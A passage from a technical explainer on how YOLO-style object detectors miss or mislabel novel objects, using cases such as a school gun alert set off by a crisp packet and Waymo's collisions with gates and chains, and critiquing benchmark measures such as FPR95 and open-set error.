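### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen and handcuffed him outside his school after a camera system reported his crisp packet as a gun. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the county's schools installed the system, made by Omnilert, in 2023. It searches images from 7,000 cameras for people and the objects around them. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it. The press reports do not specify the type of detector, so the case is not evidence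 about YOLO in particular.

Several people saw the picture before the police arrived. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports on a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026. They allege that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90% and that Omnilert's own reviewers approved it. They say three officials then recognised the packet and cancelled the alert within two minutes, but more than ten minutes later the principal sent a screenshot from the original alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. No court has ruled on these allegations, but The Banner had also reported in 2025 that officials cancelled the alert before the police search.

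Human review caught the detector's error but did not prevent its consequences. The wrong label may also have influenced the reviewers. Omnilert's spokesman told The Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen saw only a bag of crisps when police showed him the image.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. Almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even if it rarely mistakes everyday objects for guns, because it examines so many images and real guns in schools are rare. If each of the 7,000 cameras supplied one image per second for ten hours, the system would examine 252 million images a day. A false alarm in one of every 100 million images would still produce two or three false alerts a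 day.

### Would a higher threshold solve it?

Raising the confidence threshold takes seconds, but it separates novel objects from known ones only if the known ones score higher. In the earlier example, the camel scored 0.90 for "horse". A real horse half hidden by a hedge at dusk might score 0.45, so any threshold that rejects the camel would also reject this horse.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of run-time filters includes one that accepts or rejects detections by their highest logit. The sigmoid preserves order, so this is equivalent to raising the threshold on the class score. When they set the cut-off to keep 95% of YOLOv10's detections on known Pascal VOC classes, the filter also kept 92% of its detections on novel objects. If the detector had found 80% of the known objects before filtering, losing 5% of those detections would reduce its recall to 76%.

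Some objects in that test set were not novel, so the result looks somewhat worse than it is. But a model fine-tuned to reject novel objects still reported 91% of them as known ones at the same setting on Wu and colleagues' cleaner near and far test sets.

Liu and colleagues capped the scores of YOLOv9-E's boxes at 0.3 on the 3,772 added images, which they knew contained no COCO objects. Its mAP on COCO-FP rose from 50.2 to 54.5, close to the 55.6 it reached on COCO alone. A deployed detector does not have that information about its images, so it would have to cap the scores of real people and bears too. The experiment shows that high-scoring errors caused about 80% of the lost mAP, and a moderate threshold does not remove those errors.

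A stricter rule is also likely to discard the known objects that are hardest to detect. In a test on Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues discarded every box whose background score was higher than all its class scores. Most of the discarded boxes were false, so precision on BDD100K rose from 61% to 76%, but some contained real objects, and recall fell from 72% to 64%. The discarded boxes were mostly near the edge of the image, on small or partly hidden objects, or in difficult light. The detector and the rule are different here, but YOLO detectors also tend to give low class scores to distant or half-hidden people.

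A developer can set a separate threshold for each class, such as a low one for "person" and a higher one for "bench", so that missed detections fall in the classes where they do the least harm. Separate thresholds do not help distinguish a person from a mannequin, because the detector scores both as "person".

A higher threshold makes sense where a miss does little harm, as in counting customers, but is harder to justify for a gun detector. According to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), Omnilert says its system flags anything that could be a firearm and leaves the decision to trained staff. Omnilert thus accepts many false alarms in order to miss fewer guns. If the 90% rating in the Kenwood alert worked like a class score, only a threshold above 0.9 would have suppressed the alert, and such a threshold could also suppress an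 alert for a real gun half covered by a jacket.

On a road, a higher threshold can also remove a useful box. If the detector reports a horse as a pedestrian with a score of 0.46, a threshold of 0.5 removes the only box around the horse.

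## Novel objects not reported at all

The detector misses a novel object when every class score on it is below the confidence threshold. Suppose a wooden pallet lies in the lane ahead and covers 60 by 24 pixels of the shrunken image. About 30 of the 8,400 locations have their centres on the pallet, so a detector with 80 classes produces about 2,400 class scores there. Suppose the highest is 0.06, for "bench", which is below the threshold. The software then discards all 30 locations, and the pallet does not appear in the output.

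If the detector does not report an object, no later stage can recover it. The tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, has no box from which to start a track, and an out-of-distribution (OoD) filter has no detection to accept or reject. The planner receives the same object list as it would for an empty lane and keeps the car at speed.

With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would report the pallet as a "bench", but it would also report every shadow and manhole cover that scores 0.07 for some class. The mattress in the earlier toy model scored 0.004, so no usable threshold would recover it.

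A detector that reports nothing may still have responded to the object internally. Fontanel and colleagues examined this in Faster R-CNN, a non-YOLO detector whose first stage proposes regions that might hold an object of any kind and whose second stage classifies them. Among proposals that matched an object, the first stage gave an average object probability of 0.98 for known classes and 0.97 for unknown ones. Yet the best version of their full detector, which they had trained to report unknown objects, found only 5.2% of the unknown objects. Much of the loss therefore seems to occur after the first stage, although the averages leave out objects that received no proposal. YOLOv8 and its successors have no separate score for whether a region holds an object.

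### Missing a known object

Detectors also miss objects from classes they were trained to detect. The baseline detector in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) finds only 64.3% of the people in COCO images, although "person" is the most frequently labelled class in that dataset. As with the pallet, the immediate result is that the planner receives no box.

Developers can do more about missed people than about missed novel objects, because people in the test images have labels. A developer can count the misses, see that most of them are small or half hidden, and collect more images of that kind. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) measures misses for 25 classes of street obstacle seen from a pedestrian's viewpoint. Of six lightweight detectors trained on the same images, YOLO12n had the highest recall, at 0.889, so it missed 11% of the labelled obstacles. YOLOv9t had the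 best mAP, so choosing by mAP would not have given the fewest misses.

Recall for dustbins was 0.658, but all six detectors found every dog. Four of the classes have fewer than 30 test objects, so a perfect score may be based on few examples. Still, the result suggests that even a very small YOLO can find dogs reliably if dogs are one of its classes. Many detectors trained on driving datasets have no dog class, and their test sets usually don't label dogs, so missed dogs aren't counted.

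### CODA: unusual obstacles on real roads

CODA, the collection of 1,500 driving scenes introduced earlier, does have those labels. Li and colleagues ran detectors trained on three large driving datasets on it and measured average recall. This is the share of labelled objects that the detector boxed, averaged over IoU minimums from 0.50 to 0.95. They ignored the class name, so a dog boxed as a "pedestrian" counted as found. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

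| Detector | Training data | Recall on that dataset | Recall on CODA | CODA, IoU of 0.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | 42.3 | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Waymo | 47.0 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN (Swin) | Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

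None of these detectors is a YOLO model. RetinaNet is the most similar, since it scores classes the way modern YOLO models do. It also performed best, but three quarters of the objects still had no matching box, even at the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5.

RetinaNet's lead in recall came largely from producing more boxes. Its SODA10M version averaged 86 per image, compared with 21 for Cascade R-CNN. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, recall was 5.4% for RetinaNet and 5.5% for Cascade R-CNN. A vehicle that keeps only boxes above a normal confidence threshold would probably detect fewer novel objects than the table suggests.

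How Li and colleagues chose the scenes also affects the figures. For the largest part of CODA, 1,057 scenes from the Chinese ONCE dataset, their software grouped lidar points into objects and then removed every object that a Cascade R-CNN had already detected, so the remaining objects were bound to be hard for detectors. The 309 scenes from the German KITTI dataset did not go through this step. Faster R-CNN still detected only 6.7% of medium-sized and 8.3% of large objects in those scenes at an IoU of 0.5, so the selection cannot be the main reason for the low recall.

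At an IoU of 0.3, however, those two figures rose to 26.4% and 28.8%. Many of the apparent misses were boxes that fit poorly, and a box around half of a trailer is far better than no box for a car that needs to brake. Li and colleagues' lidar procedure, which needs no list of obstacle classes, found 39.6% and 63.9% at the same overlap.

Traffic cones and barriers make up most of CODA, so average scores on it are a poor measure of how well a detector finds dogs or runaway tyres. Cones are also common in ordinary street images, so a detector trained without a cone class has probably learned to treat them as background.

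### Lost cargo, debris and animals

Cargo that falls off a lorry is often small in the image. *Lost and Found* (2016) introduced a dataset of 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenes, in which the researchers placed 37 types of obstacle. In the subset that Chan and colleagues use, obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels. In an image of 640 by 640 pixels, that is about 490 pixels, or a square 22 pixels wide, which spans fewer than three cells of the finest YOLO grid.

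*On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested YOLO-World on this dataset with the prompt "unexpected items abandoned scattered along a road". At one of the five test locations, YOLO-World found 204 obstacles, missed 343 (63%) and produced 487 false detections. Average precision was 0.86 for medium-sized obstacles but 0.13 for small ones. With the same prompt at the same location, MDETR, which is not a YOLO model, missed 52% of obstacles but produced 647 false detections.

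YOLO-World is an open-vocabulary detector, so it can be prompted to find objects outside a fixed list of classes, which a standard YOLO cannot do. The figures are therefore informative about open-vocabulary detectors but only suggestive about detectors with a fixed list. The prompt was also vague. "Wooden crate" might have worked better for a wooden crate, but nobody can name an unexpected obstacle in advance.

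*Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) argues that detectors with predefined categories fail to generalize to unknown obstacles. Its system learns what a normal railway looks like and flags anything that does not fit as a possible obstacle. *Foreign Object Debris Detection for Airport Pavement Images* (2022) applies a similar approach to runways, without labelled debris, and reports finding objects that were not in its training data.

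Anomaly detectors also miss some objects. The railway study found that one common technique, which reconstructs the image and looks for differences, fails on obstacles that are small or the same colours as the background. The runway method works for objects that differ in colour from the pavement. Both a detector with a fixed class list and an anomaly detector may therefore miss a grey bolt on grey concrete. Neither study reports how often a YOLO model misses unfamiliar debris, so their case against class lists rests more on the argument about training than on measurement.

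The obvious test for animals would be *COOOL*, the "Challenge of Out-of-Label" (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024). It contains 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags. Students labelled every object in every frame, drawing over 40,000 boxes around animals. More than 10,000 boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. If a video frame is 1,920 pixels wide, resizing it for a standard YOLO model shrinks such an object to less than 17 pixels across.

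*2COOOL* (2025), the report on a follow-up workshop, presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can detect hazards absent from their training data. In the original competition, entrants received the bounding boxes along with the video and had to decide which box was the hazard, name it, and say when the driver had reacted. A good score therefore shows that a system can pick out a hazard, such as a kangaroo, once somebody has drawn a box around it, but not whether a YOLO detector would have drawn that box.

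### How many novel objects YOLOv8 ignores

The most direct figures for a YOLO with a fixed list come from Montoya and colleagues. The earlier table showed the share of novel objects that YOLOv8 reported before filtering, and the remainder is the share that it ignored. The same calculation works for the two other detectors in the study:

| Training data | Novel objects | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
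|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Near | 53–66% | 55–67% | 68–76% |
| Pascal VOC | Far | 74–84% | 79–88% | 84–93% |
| BDD100K | Everyday photographs | 94–95% | 95–96% | 71–85% |

In every group of novel objects, including those that resemble a known class, the most common outcome was that YOLOv8 did not report the object at all. A filter that runs after the detector can only mark objects that the detector reports, so with the driving model, even a perfect filter could mark at most 5% or 6% of the novel objects as unknown.

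Accuracy on known classes does not predict these rates. On Pascal VOC, RT-DETR had by far the highest mAP (70.4, compared with 54.7 for YOLOv8) but left more of the novel objects unreported. On BDD100K, the three detectors' mAPs were within about two points of one another, but RT-DETR left clearly fewer novel objects unreported.

The photographs behind the last row come from COCO and Open Images, and many of the objects in them are things like food and tableware, so the row doesn't show that a YOLO on a car would miss 95% of obstacles. A driving detector can safely ignore a bowl of fruit. As with CODA, a box that fits the object too loosely counts as a miss. The figures also depend on the confidence threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set to suit the known classes. A lower threshold would have produced more boxes.

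Even so, the pattern across the rows fits the earlier toy model, in which an object with few features of any known class scores low. Measuring how often a YOLO model misses novel objects in the road ahead of a car would require a test like CODA, which Li and colleagues did not run on YOLO.

### Ten frames in a row

A car's detector processes a stream of frames, so if it misses a tyre in one frame, it has another chance a fraction of a second later. How much this helps depends on why it missed the tyre the first time.

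Suppose a detector misses a certain kind of obstacle in 40% of frames, and the car has ten frames before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the obstacle in all ten frames is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. But if the detector never reports four in ten of these obstacles because of how they look, and always reports the rest, it misses the obstacle in all ten frames in 40% of encounters.

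Mixtures of the two are more realistic. In this table, the detector never reports some of the obstacles and misses the others at random:

| Obstacles never reported | Miss rate per frame for the others | All ten frames fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 39.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |

If one obstacle in a hundred is invisible to the detector, the overall failure rate is 100 times as high as it would be if misses were independent across frames. Tests on separate photographs cannot show which row of the table applies, because recall per frame is 60% in all four.

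Misses in successive frames are unlikely to be fully independent. At 30 frames per second, ten frames cover a third of a second. The picture of a distant object barely changes in that time, and a network given nearly the same pixels will usually produce nearly the same scores. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". In its example, a detector misses a car for three steps after the car has been tracked for some time. A tracker that treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, lowers its estimate that the car still exists from 99.9% to 11%, while one that allows for persistent misses lowers it only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors tested, though these used lidar, in one case combined with a camera, and looked for ordinary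 vehicles.

*TRIM* (2026) provides more recent, indirect evidence. It monitors the internal activity of a 3D object detector, again not a YOLO model, to predict whether the detector will miss an object. It predicted misses at the next time step as well as those at the current one, and did only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead. This would be hard to explain if each miss were independent of the last. But the labels record only that the detector missed some object in a frame, so the result may reflect difficult scenes in which it missed different objects in succession.

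Detectors can also miss an object briefly. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects whose score dips in one frame but is high in the frames before and after. Its definition only requires the score to fall by 10% to below 0.6, so a YOLO detector at the default threshold of 0.25 would still report many of these objects. A tracker can easily bridge such gaps.

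A tracker can bridge missed detections only for an object that the detector has already found. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds a safety case around a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the 40% miss rate from above, fourteen misses in a row would happen about once in 370,000 encounters if the misses were independent. If a first miss always persisted through the remaining frames, they would happen in 40% of encounters. The risk is greater for a novel object that the detector has never reported, because there is no track to cover the first nine misses.

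An object grows in the image as the car approaches, so a detector that misses it at 100 metres may detect it at 30. For a fast car this can be too late. At 25 metres per second, with half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 52 metres to stop. If the detector first reports the obstacle at 30 metres, the car hits it at 18.6 metres per second, or 67 km/h.

None of these studies followed novel objects through video with a YOLO detector, so it is not known how long such misses last. COOOL has a label for every object in every frame, so a researcher could find out by running YOLO26 on the videos and recording, for each kangaroo, the longest run of missed frames and the animal's size when the first box appeared. Until somebody does this, a developer has no good reason to multiply single-frame miss rates to estimate the chance of missing an object in several frames in a row.

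### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the agency opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the sixteen caused injuries.

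Thin barriers such as chains are hard for any camera detector to detect. A chain 3 centimetres thick, hung across a driveway 20 metres ahead, is about 2.5 pixels thick in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide for a YOLO network reduces the chain's thickness to less than one pixel. A box around the whole chain would be as wide as the driveway, and nearly everything inside it would be the road behind.

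It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Waymo's cars. The form attributes the collisions to the way the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS stands for automated driving system). This wording could describe a perception error, such as detecting a gate too late or drawing it in the wrong place, or a planning error, such as judging a correctly detected chain harmless. The form does not say outright that the system failed to detect any barrier, and the field for the cause contains only "NR" ("not reported"). The acknowledgement from NHTSA (2025) adds no explanation.

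The form also omits which sensors and what kind of detector were involved, and whether the detector's training classes included gates and chains. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the case is not evidence about YOLO or about cameras alone. It does show that a commercial fleet with several kinds of sensor repeatedly drove into stationary barriers over two years.

Waymo states that it had identified the problem before the regulator's inquiry, and that software released on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The whole fleet had the update by 26 December. The 11 December collision happened between those dates, and the form does not include the car's software version.

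### Is a miss worse than a wrong name?

Montoya and colleagues write that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misclassifying it. When an automatic brake faces a solid obstacle in the lane, the miss is worse, as many engineers would argue, because a car that mistakes a deer for a horse still slows down. But a plastic bag is better missed, since labeling it a "person" may cause a rear-end collision.

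Whether a car should brake for unfamiliar objects depends on what those objects are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that hitting a solid object does 50 times as much harm as braking for a harmless one. If p is the share of unfamiliar objects that are solid, braking for all of them does less harm than ignoring them when 50 × p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds about 2%. The factor of 50 is invented. It would be higher for a car that only slows gently when unsure, and lower on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

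If the detector only warns a driver, she has to notice any object it misses herself. She may well do so, unless she has stopped looking after years of reliable warnings. Frequent false warnings are also harmful, because she learns to ignore warnings.

When a detector is used for counting, the ranking is reversed, and a hallucinated detection is worse than a missed novel object. A camera that counts customers should output nothing for a dog or a mannequin, because detecting either one as a customer makes the count wrong.

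Hallucinated detections are also easier for developers to find than missed novel objects in all three uses. A hallucinated detection leaves a box, a score and a time in the log, and an engineer who searches the log for "pedestrian" boxes will eventually find the horse. To find a missed novel object, which leaves no entry, the engineer needs some other trace, such as a lidar return with no camera box, a human driver who braked for no recorded reason, or a damaged gate.

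## How failures on novel objects are measured

Because mAP leaves out objects whose class is not on the detector's list, researchers use other measures for novel objects. Most of these count hallucinated detections but not missed novel objects, so a detector can score well by detecting nothing unfamiliar.

In a hypothetical test that illustrates the problem, detectors A and B process the same images, which contain 100 novel objects, and an OoD filter then accepts or rejects each detection. Detector A detects 60 of the novel objects. The filter rejects 42 of them as unknown and accepts the other 18 with known class labels. Detector B detects only five, of which the filter rejects four and accepts one. Each detector also has 100 other detections that pass the filter, 80 of them correct.

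| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detections on novel objects, before filtering | 60 | 5 |
| FPR95 | 30% | 20% |
| Absolute open-set error | 18 | 1 |
| Wilderness impact | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Recall on novel objects | 42% | 4% |
| Novel objects not reported | 40 | 95 |

B looks better in the first four rows, although it missed 95 of the 100 objects.

### Counting detections

The simplest test counts detections in images that contain no known class, so every detection is an error. It needs no labelled boxes. Wu and colleagues use this test for YOLOv10 at the default threshold of 0.25.

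Counts of false detections are comparable only between detectors tested on the same images at the same confidence threshold. One image can produce several detections, so 700 detections in 1,000 images does not mean that 70% of the images had errors. A detector that reports nothing gets a count of zero, the best possible score. Its low mAP would reveal the problem, but a detector that finds every known object and ignores all novel ones would do well on both measures.

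### FPR95 and AUROC

FPR95 measures the share of detections on novel objects that the filter accepts when it is set to accept 95% of detections on known-class images. For detector A, that is 18 of 60, or 30%. The calculation excludes the 40 objects that A never boxed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a filter's performance across all its possible settings. It equals the chance that the filter rates a random detection of a known object as more familiar than a random detection of a novel one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than chance. *SAFE* (2022), which introduces an OoD filter, reports both AUROC and FPR95 but describes FPR95 as more informative for deployment, because a deployed filter runs at one setting. In one of Montoya and colleagues' tests of YOLOv8, two filters had almost the same AUROC (82.0% and 82.3%), but their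 FPR95 was 74.4% and 59.1%.

Some studies define FPR95 the other way round, as *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out. They set the filter to catch 95% of the novel objects and measure how many known ones it rejects by mistake. A value of 30% means the filter discards 30% of the known objects, such as pedestrians. Studies don't always state which version they use when they cite each other's figures.

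FPR95 can also get worse when the whole system improves. With Wu and colleagues' original driving model, a filter accepted 363 of 701 hallucinated detections on near novel objects, or 52%. After they retrained the detector to make fewer such detections, the filter accepted 80 of 133, or 60%, although the number accepted fell by more than three quarters.

### Open-set error and wilderness impact

Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of novel objects that a detector labels as a known class. It usually grows with the size of the test set, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of labelled novel objects and call the result "normalized open-set error". Detector A has a normalized open-set error of 18%.

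Wilderness impact measures how much novel objects reduce precision on the known classes:

wilderness impact = (precision without novel objects / precision with novel objects) − 1

Without novel objects, detector A's precision is 80/100, or 0.80. The 18 wrongly named novel objects lower it to 80/118, or 0.678. Wilderness impact is the first precision divided by the second, minus 1, which here is 0.18. *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) uses an equivalent formula that divides the open-set error by the number of other detections, here 18/100. Researchers commonly report wilderness impact at the confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects.

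Both measures depend heavily on the mix of objects in the test. If the test had twice as many novel objects of the same kinds, A's wilderness impact would double to 0.36 with no change in the detector.

Results for Faster R-CNN in *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) show how misleading an improvement can be. The detector learned new classes in stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
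| Absolute open-set error | 13,286 | 9,881 | 9,294 |
| Wilderness impact | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| mAP over all known classes | 56.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 |

Both open-set measures improved while the detector forgot most of its old classes. Some novel classes also became known at each stage, which left fewer novel objects to misclassify.

*Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) raises two further objections to these measures. They ignore the reverse error, in which the detector labels a known object, such as a pedestrian, as "unknown", and their values change with the detector's operating point. The paper recommends average precision for unknown objects, calculated as for any other class.

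### Recall on novel objects

Recall on novel objects, usually called unknown recall, does count misses:

unknown recall = marked unknown / (marked unknown + given a known name + not reported)

A predicted box normally counts as a match only if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. Without a filter that marks unfamiliar objects as unknown, a standard YOLO has an unknown recall of zero, even if it draws an accurate box around every deer but labels it a horse. For a car that brakes for any box, a more useful measure is the share of objects that get a box with any label. Li and colleagues scored detectors on CODA this way.

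A detector can raise its unknown recall by covering the image with "unknown" boxes. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) therefore allows at most 100 boxes per image, which is still a lot for a car that has to decide whether to brake. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) combines unknown recall with mAP on known classes in an "H-Score", their harmonic mean:

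H = 2 × mAP × recall / (mAP + recall)

When mAP on known classes and recall on unknown objects are combined as a harmonic mean, a detector with an mAP of 60 and an unknown recall of 20 scores 30, the same as a detector with 30 for both. The first is much better at finding pedestrians and the second at finding unfamiliar objects. The combined score doesn't show this trade-off, which matters most for safety.

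Precision penalises superfluous boxes, but measuring it correctly requires a label on every novel object. Suppose an image set contains 100 novel objects, of which annotators labelled only 25. A detector that correctly marks 40 objects as unknown might hit ten of the labelled ones. Its measured recall is then 10/25, or 40%, which matches its true recall of 40/100. Its measured precision is 10/40, or 25%, although all 40 detections were correct. Wan and colleagues chose recall over mAP for novel classes because of such missing labels. Recall is reliable only if the labelled objects are typical of the rest, but annotators may well overlook the same small or half-hidden objects that the detector misses.

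### A low FPR95 with most objects missed

Montoya and colleagues calculated both kinds of measure for YOLOv8. In this table of selected results, GEN is a filter that uses the class scores and LaRD is one that uses the network's internal features. The last three columns are shares of the labelled novel objects:

| Training data and test photographs | Filter | FPR95 | Marked unknown | Given a known name | Not reported |
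|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, near objects from COCO | GEN | 65.0% | 16.5% | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Pascal VOC, far objects from COCO | GEN | 67.2% | 10.1% | 14.2% | 75.7% |
| BDD100K, COCO | GEN | 71.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 94.4% |
| BDD100K, COCO | LaRD | 7.8% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| BDD100K, Open Images | LaRD | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 95.3% |

(The FPR95 values in the last two rows carry the label "Mahalanobis" in the paper. It is almost certainly the same filter, since LaRD uses the Mahalanobis distance and the paper explains that the usual feature-based filters do not work on YOLOv8.)

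A system can have a low FPR95 and still fail to report most novel objects. With an FPR95 of 1.3%, the system marked fewer than one in twenty novel objects as unknown. On the COCO photographs, replacing GEN with LaRD cut FPR95 by 64 points, but the share of novel objects that went unreported stayed at about 95%.

FPR95 excludes images in which the detector finds nothing. Faster R-CNN, trained on BDD100K, made no detections in 59% of the Open Images photographs in the older benchmark, so its FPR95 there is calculated from only the other 41%.

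FPR95 also improves when a method rejects boxes that match no labelled object. Of the YOLOv8 detections that LaRD marked as unknown in the two driving tests, only 31% and 28% matched a labelled novel object. The rest may have included real objects without labels and false alarms on scenery.

FPR95 gives some indication of how well a detector finds unknown objects. Across all their detectors and filters, Montoya and colleagues found moderate correlations (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) between the two older measures and most of the new ones.

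### Known objects in the "novel-only" images

Most published FPR95 figures for detectors come from a benchmark that Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022 with their VOS method. The detector trains on Pascal VOC or BDD100K, then runs on photographs from COCO and Open Images that should contain none of its classes. Later work repeats this assumption. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (2024), for example, states that removing overlapping categories guarantees that no known classes are present.

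Wu and colleagues tested that guarantee by running a detector with more than 500 classes on the benchmark's 1,852 Open Images photographs. They found known classes in 104 of them, or 5.6%. The 220 known objects in these photographs accounted for 12.75% of the Pascal VOC model's detections and 13.77% of the BDD100K model's. The share of detections is higher than the share of images because detectors are good at finding the objects they were trained on, and a single street photograph can contain several cars.

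If the detector finds one of these cars and the filter accepts it, both have worked correctly, but the benchmark counts a hallucinated detection. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on the "novel-only" images, of which 130 are real cars. The filter accepts 95% of the cars and 40% of the other detections:

- cars accepted: 0.95 × 130 = 123.5
- other detections accepted: 0.40 × 870 = 348
- reported FPR95: 471.5/1,000, or 47%

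The correct figure is 40%. In general, if c is the share of known objects among the detections and f is the true FPR95, the benchmark adds c × (0.95 − f) to it. The error is largest for the best filters. In this example, a perfect filter would get 12% instead of zero, while a useless one that accepts 95% of everything would get the correct 95%.

When Wu and colleagues removed the 104 images, FPR95 fell by 9.85 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K. They do not say which filter these figures refer to. The Pascal VOC figure is larger than the formula allows for any of the seven filters they list for that dataset, the best of which had an FPR95 of 53%. This may be because they removed whole images, including any other detections in them that the filter had accepted.

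Montoya and colleagues checked the benchmark by hand, including its COCO photographs. They found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, which are a Pascal VOC class. In many of the dining table images, the annotators had labelled the forks, glasses and food but not the table, so a check based on labels alone would miss it.

The benchmark is still in use. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a photograph from the COCO part in which the detector found a bottle and the filter correctly accepted it as a known object. The benchmark counts this as a failure of the filter. Known classes also inflate FPR95 in several popular image classification test sets, as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes.

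### Novel and atypical objects in the known-class images

The benchmark also assumes that the images used to set the filter contain only known objects. Wu and colleagues estimated how many contain novel objects by running a pre-trained model on them. It found novel objects in 430 of 4,952 Pascal VOC images (8.69%) and 1,652 of 10,000 BDD100K images (16.52%). The driving model makes nearly 200,000 detections on the BDD100K images, too many to check by hand.

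Novel objects in the known-class images make the filter too lenient. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 detections on these images and the filter has to accept 95% of them, so it can reject at most 50. Suppose also that 30 of the detections are camels and other novel objects that the detector labeled as known classes, and that the filter rates all 30 as the least familiar. Rejecting them is correct, but it leaves only 20 rejections for the 970 real known objects, so the filter accepts about 98% of those instead of 95%. The looser setting lets more novel objects through in the test, which raises FPR95.

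Wu and colleagues give no figure for this effect. They suggest either labelling the novel objects in these images or counting every unlabelled object as novel. The second option takes less work, but it would count a pedestrian the annotators missed as novel.

Atypical known objects, such as the Pascal VOC birds mentioned earlier, shift the setting in the same way. Filters often rate them as very unfamiliar, so a setting that keeps 95% of the known detections has to let many novel ones through. Wu and colleagues removed the atypical objects and recalculated FPR95 for seven filters on the Pascal VOC model. It fell from 53.8% to 44.7% for KNN and from 53.1% to 44.8% for BAM, the two best filters. For two others, it fell by only 0.1 percentage points, to 93.0% and 92.1%.

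Part of the gain for KNN may come from how the atypical objects were chosen. KNN scores a detection by its distance from known examples, and Wu and colleagues chose the atypical objects with a distance-based technique from the same source. Removing the known objects that such a technique ranks as most unusual is bound to help a filter that also relies on distance.

They recommend reporting figures both with and without atypical objects. The figure that includes them is more relevant to a safety claim, because a car will meet oddly dressed pedestrians and unusual bicycles. A developer who leaves atypical objects out of the calibration gets a stricter filter, which also rejects more detections of oddly dressed pedestrians.

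### The Near-OoD and Far-OoD sets

To replace the faulty test images, Wu and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 images each from more than 500 categories of Open Images. Near-OoD contains near novel objects, and Far-OoD contains far ones as well as pictures of background alone. The original YOLOv10 models made these numbers of detections, all of which count as hallucinated:

| Training data | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
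|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 946 | 440 |
| BDD100K | 701 | 666 |

In a later comparison, what appears to be the same unmodified driving model has counts of 770 and 574 instead of 701 and 666, with no explanation. Small differences between two detectors on these sets are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The sets also depend on another detector. Wu and colleagues' software downloads candidate images and runs YOLOE, an open-vocabulary member of the YOLO family, on them with the names of the known classes as prompts. It discards any image in which YOLOE detects a known class with a score of at least 0.25. A person can then optionally check the remaining images.

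This procedure can go wrong in two ways. If YOLOE misses a distant pedestrian, the image stays in the set, and a detector that correctly finds the pedestrian is marked wrong. If YOLOE mistakes a mannequin for a person, the software discards the kind of image that the test needs. The second error makes the sets easier, particularly for detectors that share YOLOE's weaknesses. COCO-FP has the opposite bias, because Liu and colleagues kept only images that had fooled a detector. The true rate for such objects may lie between the results of the two approaches. Montoya and colleagues avoided the problem by inspecting every image themselves, which takes more work and still depends on what people notice.

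Even with perfectly clean Near-OoD and Far-OoD sets, the test would measure only hallucinated detections, because it counts predicted boxes without comparing them with labelled novel objects.

### Web photographs and driving video

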